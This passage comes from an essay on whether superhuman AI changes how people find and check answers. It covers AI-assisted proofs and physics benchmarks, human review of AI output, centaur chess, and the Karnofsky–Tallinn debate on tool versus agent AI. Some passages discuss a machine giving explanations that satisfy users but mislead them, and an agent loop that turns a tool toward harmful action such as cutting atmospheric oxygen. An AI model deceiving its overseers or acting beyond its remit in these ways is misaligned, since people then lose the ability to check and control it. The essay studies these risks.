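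However, there are many possible links, and most are worthless. Almost any two topics in medicine have inflammation in common, for example, so someone has to judge which few links deserve a trial. Linking is a large part of science but probably not all of it, because some discoveries did not come from combining published findings. When Georg Cantor showed in the 1870s that some infinite collections are larger than others, he introduced a way of comparing them that other mathematicians had to learn from him.

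### Fifty unpublished calculations

It is hard to test whether a model can produce new answers, because the tester needs to know the answer while the model must not have seen it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for problems they had solved but not published, and collected 50 in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field would take considerably longer. Each agent tried the problems once with web search and once without.

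| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.33 per problem with web search. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. At first Astra seemed to have made several other mistakes, but the physicists checked their own solutions and found that the errors were theirs.

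Web search made little difference to the scores. Each agent attempted each problem only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems mean little. GLM scored lower with web search largely because a single wrong sign spread through a set of linked problems. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. They can't rule out that some answers had leaked, since some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

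Assuming little leaked, these agents produced answers that nobody had published, which a search engine cannot do. But a pocket calculator can do this too. If someone uses one to multiply two random ten-digit numbers, probably nobody had ever written down the answer to that problem before. Newness alone is therefore very easy to achieve, and it is more useful to ask how much of the method people had already worked out.

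Chandra and colleagues describe the physics problems as "turn-the-crank", meaning that a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. One concerns black holes in four-dimensional space-time and closely follows a published paper that used five dimensions. The solver has to find or remember that paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, handling the points where they become infinite correctly. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Gemini and GLM, using web search, got the problem wrong because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. At least on this problem, they retrieved an existing answer when they needed to work out a new one.

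*PHYRD* (2026) tries to measure this difference directly. Its "Reproduce" tasks require deriving a published formula, while its 43 "Discover" tasks change an object or condition in a published paper, so the solver must check which of the old relations still hold and replace those that don't. But even the Discover tasks do not require settling an open question in physics.

Chandra and colleagues also point out that before anyone can do a calculation, someone has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked to suggest problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. They admit that other researchers' experiences may differ, and a counterexample appeared in mathematics in August 2026.

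### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Some zeros are easy to find: −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by more than a constant times √*x* log *x*.

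Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Earlier mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2, and Claude built on their work to raise that figure to 67.2 percent. Chandra and colleagues rarely see this kind of move from a hard problem to an easier one. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, whom TechSpot quotes, took the result as further evidence that AI can do interesting research beyond solving the specific problems people give it. Another mathematician, James Maynard, did not see how such methods could settle the hypothesis itself.

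On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine account that contrasts the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert work with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

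This is a new answer to a question that had been open for 167 years, so nobody could have retrieved it. It is less clear whether it contains a new kind of mathematics. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a very early analysis suggested the proof uses the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields. Torres also reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has begun a readable guide to the proof, with a census of the published results it uses.

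All this is consistent with Tao's second route, a new connection between existing areas. If so, the proof resembles Swanson's work on a much larger scale, with the important difference that it proves every link. It may also contain ideas that no mathematician has had before, but extracting them from 17 million lines of code will take a long time. Even if it contains none, it would still be a discovery by any ordinary standard, since mathematicians would have given a person who did the same thing their highest prizes.

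Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Williams reports that Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Torres adds that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. If the draft had been sound, an answer would already have existed when Claude and Alpöge finished theirs, but only a few people would have known about it.

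### Disputes over who came first

Two other results of 2026 led to real disputes of this kind. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**

Here **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity, or internal friction, and **f** any outside force. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, and a proof of blowup under a smooth outside force counts as a solution under its rules. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that an internal AI system had produced such a proof.

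Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced related results with Alpöge, showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, also blow up under a smooth force. Tao (2026) explains the method, which comes from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method builds a solution in stages, each adding a finer ripple than the last. The slower motion already in the fluid amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the next stage begins. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed an outside force that was not perfectly smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster removed that limitation with considerable help from AI.

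Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster believed OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company said that the prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, describes a chain of contributions that began with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, continued with Alpöge, Buckmaster and their AI models, and then moved to OpenAI's large internal effort. The researcher objects that OpenAI's paper names only "OPENAI" as its author, so readers cannot tell who or what supplied the strategy.

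The other dispute is about biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

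These cases show why newness is hard to use as a test. Calling an answer new requires showing that nobody already had it, and the people most likely to have it are researchers who haven't published yet. No search would find their drafts. AI companies rarely disclose all their training data, and researchers now discuss unfinished work with AI models every day. The enzyme case is also complicated because the DNA sequences were already in the databases. In one sense, the agents retrieved something other people had stored, although nothing in the databases identified the sequences as an enzyme system like CRISPR.

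An answer can also be partly new. In Simon's example, someone who hears a single click while turning a safe's dials does not know the combination but has a hundred times fewer settings to try. A rumour that a method is beginning to work contains no proof, but it can save a researcher from pursuing dozens of others. Human mathematicians also benefit from such rumours, and from knowing which problems their rivals have stopped working on. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it. If any such help disqualified a discovery, hardly any human discovery would count either.

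The disputes are mainly about how to divide credit among people, companies and machines. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed OpenAI's announcement in the same way. These disputes matter less for the comparison with search engines. When Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their work, they had a smooth-force result for the Euler equations and believed they had one for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. Even if OpenAI had known this, someone or something still had to extend it to the full Navier–Stokes equations. Search engines had been able to find the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for some time, but ranking it would not have produced the missing steps.

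The disputes matter more for whether the AI was superhuman, meaning better than the best experts at the whole task. If people chose the problem and supplied a promising method, the machine may have been superhuman only at the remaining work, though that could change quickly. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released proofs of blowup with no outside force, for both sets of equations. Tao describes both proofs as relying heavily on AI, and notes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes that experts had expected to work. In that case, AI helped people carry out an approach they already had in mind. The proof starts with an approximate solution found by computer, which repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

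### What thinking alone can discover

The results of 2026 are strongest in mathematics, where a researcher needs no laboratory. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes three barriers that a superhuman machine would face. They offer a way to judge how far such success might extend to the rest of science.

The first barrier is intellectual. Some answers are easy to check but hard to find, perhaps even for a machine far more capable than any person. Nielsen stresses that such a machine could still know vastly less than everything. The second barrier is the need for resources. The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson were very clever, but they still needed an enormous particle accelerator. Intelligence can reduce the cost, for instance through better detectors, but it can't remove it.

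The third barrier is experiment. Nielsen disagrees both with people who think a superhuman machine could discover everything by thinking and with those who think experiments would always hold it back. He imagines someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, who might be able to work out that molecules such as DNA are possible but could not deduce that human bodies use them. That depends on accidents of evolution, so it has to be found by observation. Contingent facts like this dominate fields such as medicine, climate science and psychology.

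The doctor choosing a blood thinner would face the same barrier with patients whom the main trial of apixaban excluded because their kidneys were too weak. An assistant could estimate how the drug would build up in these patients, perhaps better than any pharmacologist, but it could not learn from the trial how often they bleed or have strokes. Similarly, the Claude agents could find an enzyme system in recorded DNA, but as of early October nobody knew what it did.

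Greater intelligence can reduce the number of observations needed. Nielsen wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have thought its way to nuclear weapons without many experiments. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that it could have inferred from the Sun alone that very large explosions were possible, because no fuel known at the time could have kept the Sun burning. Nielsen accepts that a clever reasoner can sometimes infer a surprising amount from little evidence. But a reasoner who suspected that an unknown source of energy existed would still be far from knowing which metal to mine for a weapon.

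Where people already have an accurate theory, Nielsen expects machines to discover a great deal by thought. His best example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret while others listen. In a version published in 1976, they openly choose a prime number such as 23 and a base such as 5. One secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by 23, and both get a remainder of 2. A listener knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer work out the shared secret in a reasonable time.

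Mathematicians had known the necessary arithmetic for centuries, and the discovery required no new observation. Nielsen therefore regards it as a new phenomenon hidden in existing ideas, rather than as mere engineering. It goes beyond Swanson's kind of link, because someone had to conceive of the effect as well as find the arithmetic that produces it.

Physics may contain many such phenomena. In principle, the behaviour of water follows from the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics. But as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, nobody had derived the Navier–Stokes equations from it, let alone turbulence. People learned about waves and whirlpools by watching water. A machine that could deduce such behaviour from the underlying law might find effects in other materials that nobody has yet seen. Nielsen thinks this would give the machine new kinds of power, some of them dangerous.

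His account explains the pattern of results in 2026 fairly well. Mathematics has no experimental barrier, and the problems in *TheoPhysEval* included the theories needed to solve them. Chandra and colleagues note that independent agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, where the main aim is to find theories that describe the actual world. None of the year's results is a clear example of a new physical phenomenon deduced from a known law, which is what Nielsen has in mind. In 2023 he suspected that AI systems for designing proteins might already be close to this, and that they might be using design principles their makers had not noticed.

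## Whether people can still check and improve the answers

Users of a search engine have to judge for themselves whether a new answer is right. Another proposed mark of a qualitative shift is that users of an assistant better than any expert could no longer judge its answers or add anything to them. But people who can't improve an answer may still be able to check it. For example, most people who fail to solve a crossword clue can still see that the solution fits once a friend tells them.

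### Answers that are easy or hard to check

It can be easy to check that an answer works and very hard to check that it is the best one. A driver can check a suggested route by following it on a map, but checking that no other route is faster takes much more work. Yudkowsky (2012) uses Rubik's cube as a similar example in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Anyone can test a solution by making the moves, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer.

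Yudkowsky was replying to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, showing users a plan and leaving the decision to them. Yudkowsky doubted that users could always judge the plan. Suppose Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, shows that a player must move a pawn or lose the game. The only full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a numerical rating of the position at the end of each. Or suppose a machine produces a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. Nobody can work out unaided whether the protein will even fold into the predicted shape.

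People can still test both answers without following the reasoning. A chess player can try the pawn move against a strong opponent. A laboratory can make the protein and determine its structure with X-rays, though only a trial in patients would show whether it cures anything. People then rely on experiment instead of judgement, which takes time and money and is sometimes unsafe. Experiment does not help with a plan that people can try only once. Yudkowsky does not think that requiring understandable plans would be enough either, since a machine might then find explanations that satisfy its user but lead to a bad result.

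When people can't test an answer, they can consider how often the assistant has been right before. After *n* right answers and no wrong ones, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred right answers in a row would put the error rate below about 1 percent, but it would take three million to put it below one in a million. This statistical rule assumes that the next question is like the earlier ones. A good record is therefore weakest as evidence about rare, disastrous mistakes and about unusual questions, where a superhuman assistant would be most valuable.

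Experts also make mistakes when they check answers. The physicists first marked some of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong, but could still recognise them as right when they looked again, so the model had become better than they were at solving the problems but not yet at judging the answers.

### Valid proofs that nobody has understood

Formal proofs are the easiest answers to check, because a simple program can do it. Reading the 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

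Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Reading it at a line a second would take under three days, but nobody could follow it at that speed. A shorter proof is also not always easier to follow. According to Rubinstein, the edition meant to be readable is about four times as long as the compact one.

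People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. Two lines of code state that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3,

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Lean would reject any attempt to prove it, but a different mistake could leave a statement that is true and much easier to prove than the intended one.

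Anyone who knows Lean would notice the mistake about Fermat, but other statements are much harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced that its system had proved in Lean, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the hardest ones, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the system had proved it. Some other proofs do not cover what a reader might assume. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems. In around 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

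The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it before the proof existed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support putting the rest of mathematics into Lean but think that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library would affect everything that people and machines later built on it.

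The checking program can also have bugs, and in 2026 AI agents became very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one response, a new checker called con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche later accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude had also helped to write. Other checkers reduce this circularity. Lean's older official checker had accepted the proof about con-leche, and checkers by other programmers also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

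Mathematicians could therefore be confident within a day that the hypothesis was true, but they are taking longer to understand why. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking statements in classical terms, but it does not fully prove any of them and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

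A mathematician who only wants to use a result loses little by not understanding its proof. Mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and few people mastered the thousands of pages in the original classification of finite simple groups. But each of those pages had an author who could answer questions about it. Without an author to ask, it is hard to tell which parts of a proof are essential, whether the method would work elsewhere or what to try next.

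### Authors who must explain their papers

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers solving important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. They fear that some speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers.

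For the 2027 conference, the STOC organisers therefore require a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help prepare the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, though the organisers expect reviewers to use it to support their own judgement.

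Under these rules, a correct proof of an important theorem can fail because nobody can explain it. That would have been strange when finding a proof usually required understanding it. The video is an imperfect test, since an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI, and no one asks questions during a recording. A live examination would be harder to prepare for, but it would take much more of the reviewers' time.

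Reviewers are already short of time. The two previous STOC conferences each drew about 800 papers, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 in 2027. The public list has 1,665. If each paper has a video of the required length, watching them all once would take 555 to 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per person if the 99 committee members split them evenly. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. Papers take less work to produce with AI, but a person still needs about as long as before to understand one.

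### When a reviewer makes the answers worse

A person can also review an AI's answers without fully understanding them, and whether this helps depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI gives the right answer with probability *A*. The reviewer spoils a right answer with probability *a* and repairs a wrong one with probability *b*. The final answer is then right with probability

*A*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *A*)*b*

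The first term covers right answers that survive the review, and the second, wrong answers that the reviewer repairs. The reviewer helps if repairs outnumber spoiled answers, so that (1 − *A*)*b* is greater than *Aa*. This is true when *A* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). A reviewer who spoils a tenth of right answers and repairs four-tenths of wrong ones breaks even when 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, of the answers were right before the review.

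| AI alone | AI with this reviewer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | +10 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 |
| 99% | 89.5% | −9.5 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to repair and more right answers to spoil. When the AI is right 95 percent of the time, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a useful reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99 percent, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

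In practice, *a* and *b* would also change as the AI improved. Its remaining mistakes would probably be subtler, which would lower *b*. Reviewers who had learned that the AI was usually right might stop objecting, which would push both numbers toward zero. Like the man who placed AlphaGo's stones, they would then do no harm but would not catch mistakes either.

In this model, if the AI's accuracy rises from 79 to 81 percent, the reviewer in the table goes from slightly useful to slightly harmful. The results hardly change, but a manager who looks only at accuracy now has a reason to remove the reviewer, and that reason grows stronger with every further improvement in the AI.

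However, the formula counts all mistakes equally. In 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewer spoils 95 correct answers and repairs 20 wrong ones. The review would still be worthwhile if each repair mattered, on average, more than 4.75 times as much as each spoiled answer. For example, a doctor might often replace an acceptable drug with a slightly worse one but occasionally stop a fatal overdose. She would do better if she intervened only when the answer looked dangerous, because that would lower *a* while keeping her most valuable repairs.

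### The history of human-computer chess teams

Chess shows what can happen as *A* rises over several decades. After losing to computers, Kasparov promoted games in which people and machines played as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes the aim as the highest level of chess ever played. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters with strong machines. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes a passage in which Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at directing the computers' analysis and concludes that a good process can matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

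The teams' advantage was less clear than this story suggests, even in those years. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* takes 850 performances from 2005 to 2008 by players in tournaments that allowed computer help, and compares them with about as many by computers alone from the same years. It judges the moves with a later program, Stockfish 4. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's move, but did not quite match the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors. A team could choose the best move more often and still lose the advantage through a few worse mistakes.

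People contributed for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes how he could still beat opponents who relied on their programs. In one game, the programs of the time rated castling best on the 21st move, but it led to an endgame with an extra pawn and no way to win. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. The programs had not searched far enough ahead to detect the difference. In the model's terms, he had found and corrected one of their wrong answers.

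Edwards then won the 32nd world championship, whose final began in 2020, but he says he needed considerable luck. He finished with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. He thinks programs based on neural networks have closed most of the gaps that people used to exploit. He believes the main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns, because a plan there may take dozens of moves to have any effect. In American Chess Magazine (2023), he adds that players must not let their own favourite openings overrule the program.

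Draws are the most visible sign of the change, but they are hard to interpret. In Edwards's final, 119 of the 136 games were drawn, according to the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The last-place player lost 13 games, so only four of the 120 games among the other 16 players were decisive. But The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 percent of games in the 28th final were also drawn, and that its winner still credited success to giving the computer better ideas than the opponent did. The Spectator points out that stronger players make fewer mistakes and therefore draw more often. Many draws could mean that people add nothing, or that they add too little to turn a draw into a win.

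People are also no longer needed to choose between chess programs that disagree. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says this was once the human partner's main contribution. Engines later became so strong that the human's choice stopped being useful. DeepMind researchers have since combined up to ten chess systems with different strategies, and a program decides which of them to use. The combination played better than AlphaZero, one of DeepMind's strongest chess programs, did alone. Combining different players still helps, even when all of them are programs.

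### Experiments with people and AI

Chess is unusually favourable to computers, so experiments on other tasks are a better test of the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

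| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but the better AI systems did worse with people than alone. The model predicts this pattern if *a* and *b* stay roughly the same while *A* rises. The pattern also explains why a company can truthfully report that its assistant improves doctors' accuracy even if the assistant would be more accurate on its own.

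Two experiments in the collection allow a closer test because the AI was right 73 percent of the time in both. In the first, which involved identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. To raise the AI's score by 17 points, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its mistakes, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. In the second, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone, little better than guessing, and 69 percent with the AI. Because a review is either fake or genuine, reversing about 9 percent of the AI's answers at random would have produced the same score. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust it.

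Neither an explanation from the AI nor a statement of its confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together. This is some evidence that explanations alone won't keep people good judges of AI answers, though the systems in these experiments gave much less complete explanations than current assistants can.

The experiments also leave out some of the best reasons for people to work with AI. People made the final decision in over 95 percent of cases, and most tasks offered a fixed set of choices. In the smaller group of tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or picture, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, and Alpöge's months of work with Claude may have been one of these.

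More recent evidence from medical diagnosis favours combining people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different mistakes. The researchers combined separate diagnoses rather than having people review the AI's answers.

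This can raise the break-even point a lot. Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and overrule the AI only if both disagree with it. If all their mistakes are independent, they overturn a right answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and correct a wrong one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they help until the AI is right about 94 percent of the time. A single doctor who always overruled the AI when they disagreed would help only until it reached 80 percent. Kasparov was right that the process matters, but an AI that keeps improving will eventually pass the higher break-even point too. Doctors who consult the same assistant before they answer would also lose the independence that makes their votes useful.

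In research, AI models can produce more work than people can fully check. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, comments on an experiment in which eight language models extracted hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of published studies. Together they took less than an hour, whereas a person would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the kind of data. A researcher could check a sample of each kind, let the models handle the kinds they extract well and do the rest by hand. If 300 sampled entries of one kind contained no mistakes, the error rate for that kind would probably be below about 1 percent. The researcher would still contribute by deciding where to trust the models, although nobody would read most of their output.

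### Choosing the questions and the values

Even if people can no longer improve the answers, they may still choose the questions and decide what matters. The 82-year-old man who needs a blood thinner might fear a stroke more than bleeding, or the reverse. An assistant can estimate both risks better than his doctor, but those estimates don't determine which risk he ought to prefer. The joint-accuracy formula doesn't apply to his choice, because he isn't trying to match a correct answer the assistant already has.

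This is a real role, and the chess results don't threaten it, because they don't show what people should value. But the man chooses between outcomes as the assistant describes them. If neither he nor his doctor can check the estimated risk of bleeding, an error in it could lead him to choose against his own values without noticing, even though the choice is still his.

Choosing a research question is also partly a skill, and Claude's move from the Riemann hypothesis to an easier problem suggests that machines can become good at it. People choose good questions partly because they understand earlier answers. STOC's organisers worry about authors who can't name the natural next steps. If researchers stopped understanding their field's results, they might still have the right to set its direction but no longer know enough to do it well.

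The user of such an assistant would be in a similar position to a surgeon's patient. Patients decide whether to have an operation and what they hope to gain from it, but most can't judge the surgeon's technique. They rely on training, licences, the threat of lawsuits and second opinions from other surgeons. Improving a search engine would not have put its users in that position. The patient's protections depend on other people who understand surgery. If an assistant were better than every expert, most useful second opinions would have to come from other machines, as they already do when one program checks a proof that another has written.

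## Tools that advise and systems that act

A doctor who can't check an AI assistant's advice can still ignore it, provided the assistant only gives advice. Some writers therefore hold that the important change comes when a system starts taking actions instead of recommending them. Others think superhuman AI could remain tool AI, which shows its users information or plans and leaves deciding and acting to them.

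### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky set out the case for tool AI in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype. They published it as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, the program displays a route, and the user can add a condition, such as avoiding a certain road, and get another route. The car stays where it is until somebody drives it. Karnofsky then sketched a program for a far more capable AI of the same type. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

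```
goal = interpret(request)
best_score = lowest possible score
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = rate(outcome, goal)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. The program then goes through a list of possible actions. For each one, "predict" uses a fixed collection of data, larger than any person could absorb, to estimate what would happen if somebody took that action. Then "rate" scores the outcome against the goal, and the "if" lines keep the best action found so far. Finally, "report" displays the best action, divided into its parts, with predictions for different times and assumptions. If a driver wants to reach the airport and the list contains routes of 40, 35 and 50 minutes, the program displays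 the 35-minute route. Karnofsky thought only "predict" would need abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time.

Holden Karnofsky developed the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 essay, excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both calculate which action would score highest, but a tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky noted that most existing software can run as a tool. For example, IBM's quiz program Watson answered aloud on television, but it could have listed its candidate answers with their scores instead. He argued that such a program may misread a question but has no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't reward it for bringing about a particular outcome. People could even use a superhuman tool to work out how to build a safe agent before building one.

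### From reporting to acting

If a programmer replaces "report" with "carry out", the program that displayed the route to the airport drives the car there. Tallinn objected that this change is very easy to make, since someone need only write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and takes it. His example was a master program that keeps querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The repetition matters as much as the acting, because after each action the master program can give the tool the result and query it again. The tool then no longer works from fixed data, and the system can respond to whatever gets in its way.

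Karnofsky agreed that the change would probably be trivial. He doubted that a program that could only send data would accomplish as much as a well-funded person with a body, though he thought it could probably overpower people. His main answer was that connecting a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and he expected people to connect software to the world only once they were very confident that this was safe. He thought anyone greedy enough to connect it sooner would also ignore any theory of how to build safe agents, so he recommended security measures to stop such people.

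Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as more than 99 percent confidence that the first general AI would be a tool, that its calculations would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn put the chance that all three conditions would hold at less than 10 percent based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1 percent once he considered the other evidence. Three independent conditions with a 90 percent chance each would all hold about 73 percent of the time, so Tallinn must also have thought that some of them were individually unlikely.

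Tallinn was mostly right on the human question. Companies found self-driving cars tempting enough to spend many years and billions of dollars on them. Language models were much easier to connect. The software that runs an agent's commands and lets the model respond to the results is essentially Tallinn's master program.

### The choices hidden in a report

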